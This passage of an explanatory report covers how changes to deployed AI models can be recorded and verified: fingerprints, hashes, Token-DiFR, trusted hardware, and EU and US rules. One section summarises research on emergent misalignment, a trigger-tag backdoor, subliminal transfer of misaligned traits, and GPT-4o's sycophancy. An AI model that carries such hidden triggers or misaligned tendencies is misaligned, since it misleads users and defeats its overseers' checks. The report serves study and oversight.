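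Snapshots do not last for ever. When OpenAI shuts a model down, its standard API stops accepting requests for it. Anthropic has said it will not retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. It has also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, but says it can't keep them all available because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic can therefore compare an old version with a new one years later, while its customers can't put new questions to a retired model and have only the answers they saved.

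### Release notes, prompts and fingerprints

Some release notes give little more than a date. OpenAI updated chat-latest, which points to the latest model in ChatGPT, on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each changelog entry contains an announcement of the update, a notice that more will follow, and a link to another page for any description. A more useful entry, from 30 October, announced that OpenAI's service for running agents would by default shorten long conversations in the background, instead of making the agent wait. A developer whose agent began losing track of details that week would know to check this change first.

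Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's since the May 2025 incident. A shop that builds a chatbot through an API writes its own prompt, so it has to keep its own history of changes.

Published documents can also change, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 did, so anyone using them as evidence should save dated copies.

In November 2023, OpenAI began attaching a short code called a system fingerprint to answers from two of its models. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the code as an identifier for the weights, infrastructure and other settings behind an answer. The company expected its updates to change the code a few times a year. Customers could also supply a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, to make answers more repeatable.

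The fingerprint did not reliably show whether the model had changed. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests at temperature zero with the same prompt and seed returned the same fingerprint but four different texts. A developer who tried to track updates reported the opposite problem in a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, where four requests to the same model returned two different fingerprints. OpenAI may have been running the model on several configurations at once, in which case a new fingerprint could just mean that a different machine had answered.

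Even so, software could record the fingerprint automatically with every answer. OpenAI now marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated on its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*. GPT-6 Astra also returns no log probabilities, so customers cannot track them. It does not let customers set the temperature either, so the border-input method loses the low temperature it depends on. Customers therefore have to rely more on OpenAI's own account of what it changed.

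### Checking the record against the weights

The simplest check uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one weight changes the code completely, and two different files have a negligible chance of sharing a code. A digital signature also proves who issued the file. Anyone who downloads an open model can use both to confirm that they have exactly what the developer released.

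A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not how they differ. Reordering a network's units would change the hash even though the network would still compute the same function. Customers also can't use a hash to check which weights a remote server is running, because a company could publish the hash of one set and run another. For a closed model, a published hash is more useful as a commitment. If a provider publishes one today, an auditor who gains access next year can check whether the weights the provider hands over are the ones it had when it published the hash.

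A customer can check a running service by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy, but word-for-word comparison doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several API services and to their own copies of two open models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of software differences and rounding.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way around this. Many serving programs draw a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the customer and the provider use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so the customer can work out which token the provider should have chosen. The method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token fell short:

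δ = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (z_c + T·g_c)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i in the trusted copy, gᵢ is its random number, T is the temperature, and c is the token the provider returned. The table applies this to the customer-support assistant from the start of the report, at temperature 1, with invented random numbers.

| Next step | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
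| Escalate | 1.35 | 1.6 | 2.95 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The provider should return "escalate". If it returns "look up order" instead, δ is 0.25, and if it returns "deny request", δ is 3.45. Without the seed, "look up order" would look normal because it is the most probable step. Rounding can reverse the order of two nearly tied totals and produce a small gap, so Karvonen and colleagues average δ over many tokens and limit the influence of extreme values.

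When the provider was running the right model, over 98% of its tokens matched the trusted copy's. Token-DiFR detected models quantized to four bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999, using 300 tokens of output. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the provider stores its calculations for earlier tokens less precisely. Checking an answer is typically three to five times as fast as generating it again, because the trusted copy can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

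The researchers also simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the most likely candidates. This resembles the fault that made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token. Token-DiFR detected the simulated bug in Llama 3.1 8B from a modest amount of text, so a provider could use the method to find faults in its own service.

Differences in hardware and software weaken the test. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several kinds of chip as legitimate, the basic version could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of their three models. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored most of the lost sensitivity. For the same model, one widely used program for running models differed from another about as much as the less precise storage did. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide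 whether such a difference is acceptable.

For a closed model, only the provider, or an auditor it gives the weights to, can run this check. Customers of open models can already run it at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, if they know the full input, including any hidden system prompt.

A provider could also send a compressed sample of its activations with each answer. The researchers' version detected four-bit quantization from two tokens. But the sample proves only that the right model processed the text at some point. A dishonest provider could produce an answer by other means and then run the right model over it, though that would use the computing power it had hoped to save.

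### Hardware that vouches for its software

Some recent chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the server's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip can sign a statement containing hashes of the software loaded there and, if the system is designed for it, a hash of the model's weights. The customer then compares these hashes with the expected ones.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the case that matters most to a busy provider, the protected service produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, output fell 15% and the first token took 71 milliseconds instead of 65.

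This requires the customer to trust the company that made the chip instead of the provider. It also works only if the provider agrees to offer such statements and uses software that outsiders can inspect, since otherwise they can't know what the hashes stand for. If the provider does both, a customer could monitor even a closed model by asking for the hash of its weights every day and checking that it stays the same. Like the most sensitive statistical tests, this would flag harmless changes along with harmful ones.

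Cryptographic proofs need no special chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it, without revealing them. These proofs currently take far too long to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs 2,646 seconds to prove one token from Llama 2 7B, or more than a week for a 250-token answer. An earlier system, zkLLM, would take about 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model, plus about 23 days of preparation.

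All four checks can confirm that the provider is using the same weights as before, but they can't show whether an assistant's memory has filled up or the questions have changed.

### What regulators can ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for systems it calls high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must log events automatically while they run, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs mainly record what happened during use. A separate file, the technical documentation, must describe the changes the supplier makes over the system's lifetime.

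The supplier must also carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how the system performs once people are using it. Of the Act's requirements, this comes closest to a record of effects. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules, unless the supplier planned and documented the change at the first assessment.

These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

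The Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date. Those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to update a standard form when the model changes and to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build on the model can get part of it. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but does not require them to publish it.

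In December 2022, the US Congress wrote into law the idea behind the Food and Drug Administration's 2019 proposal for medical software. A company can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its product. In its guidance, the agency asks for a description of the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency may also require the company to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

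In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, worked on the monitoring of deployed AI systems. NIST does not regulate companies, so its recommendations are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Most of these records exist for regulators and business customers, and the people who use a system may never see them. A shop's refund chatbot, for example, would not normally count as high-risk in the EU. The company that supplies the chatbot's model has to document it, and the shop can ask for some of that information. The shop's customers have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, but the AI Act gives them no general right to be told that it has started refusing more refunds. Some records may need to stay confidential because they can contain trade secrets or help people get around safeguards.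 A short public notice giving the date and general nature of each change would reveal much less than those records.

### What a log entry leaves out

An update log describes what a developer did, which can be a poor guide to what the model will do. Suppose an entry reads "fine-tuned on 6,000 programming examples". Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o this way in *Emergent Misalignment*. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant gave them code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

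The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions that brought out the problem well, and some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, and other models were less affected than GPT-4o.

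Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. The assistant's responses were the same with and without the legitimate reason, so a log that recorded only the code would have had identical entries for a model that became broadly misaligned and one that did not.

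Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular tag. This model gave misaligned answers to about half of the eight questions when the tag was included, but the rate was below 0.1% without it. A provider that compared the old and new versions on ordinary prompts would probably have found nothing, even if it had known from its log exactly when to look.

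A log can mislead even when someone has inspected the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only plain lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

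Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers had a model trained on insecure code write number sequences, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. Language models asked to find the hidden trait in the data failed to do so.

The small model used earlier to show why the prompt "x" can reveal unrelated training also helps explain this result. Training on programming questions moved its two weights from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.53, 0.31), which raised the score after a programming question from 1.8 to 1.9 and the score after "x" from 1.1 to 1.15. This changed version can serve as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which is trained only to match the teacher's score after "x". The training moves the copy's weights in the direction of the activations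 for "x", (1, 2), until they reach (0.51, 0.32) and its score after "x" is 1.15. Its score after a programming question also rises to 1.85, halfway to the teacher's, although it was not trained on any programming questions.

The shared starting point is essential. Suppose the student had started with weights of (0.2, 0.9). Its score after "x" would have been 2.0, and matching the teacher would have meant lowering it by 0.85. That would also have lowered its score after a programming question by 0.85, from 1.5 to 0.65, further from the teacher's 1.9.

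Cloud and colleagues prove a general form of this result. If the teacher and the student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, on any subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher and will usually move it closer. In their experiments, traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models. A useful log would therefore record which model generated the training data and what that model was built on. An entry such as "Fine-tuned on 10,000 number sequences" would be accurate but almost useless, because it omits both.

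The same gap appeared in a real product, GPT-4o. OpenAI knew which reward signal it had added but did not foresee that the model would become sycophantic.

### What a log is good for

A log is useful even if it predicts nothing, because people can use it to decide when to test. If the shop wants to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 5%, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm in a year, testing every hour takes about 2,160 answers per test, or almost 19 million a year. If a log lists 20 changes a year and the shop tests only after those, it can divide the 5% risk among 20 tests. Each test then takes about 1,110 new answers, or about 22,000 a year in total, and the answers collected after one change can serve as the reference for the next.

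A team that relies on the log would miss anything that never enters it, such as a hidden fault or a memory that slowly fills up. It could add a cheaper routine test to look for these problems. The log also has to be public when the change happens. Together AI's changelog confirmed a change that outsiders had already detected, but a customer who had read the entry that day would not have needed the detector.

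Logs also help people recover the earlier version. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update within about a day because it still had the previous model. An investigator with both versions can compare their activations, or undo one recorded change at a time and test again. Anthropic used the second method on the Claude Code system prompt in April 2026, and needed a record of what the prompt had contained to know which lines to remove.

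Third, a log can help find the cause of a change. Outputs alone can't distinguish a doubled temperature from halved weights in the last step. If the log is complete and records a new temperature setting on the day the answers changed, but no change to the weights, the temperature is almost certainly the cause.

Someone still has to connect an entry in the version record with the symptoms. Anthropic did not immediately make that connection after its routine traffic change on 29 August 2025.
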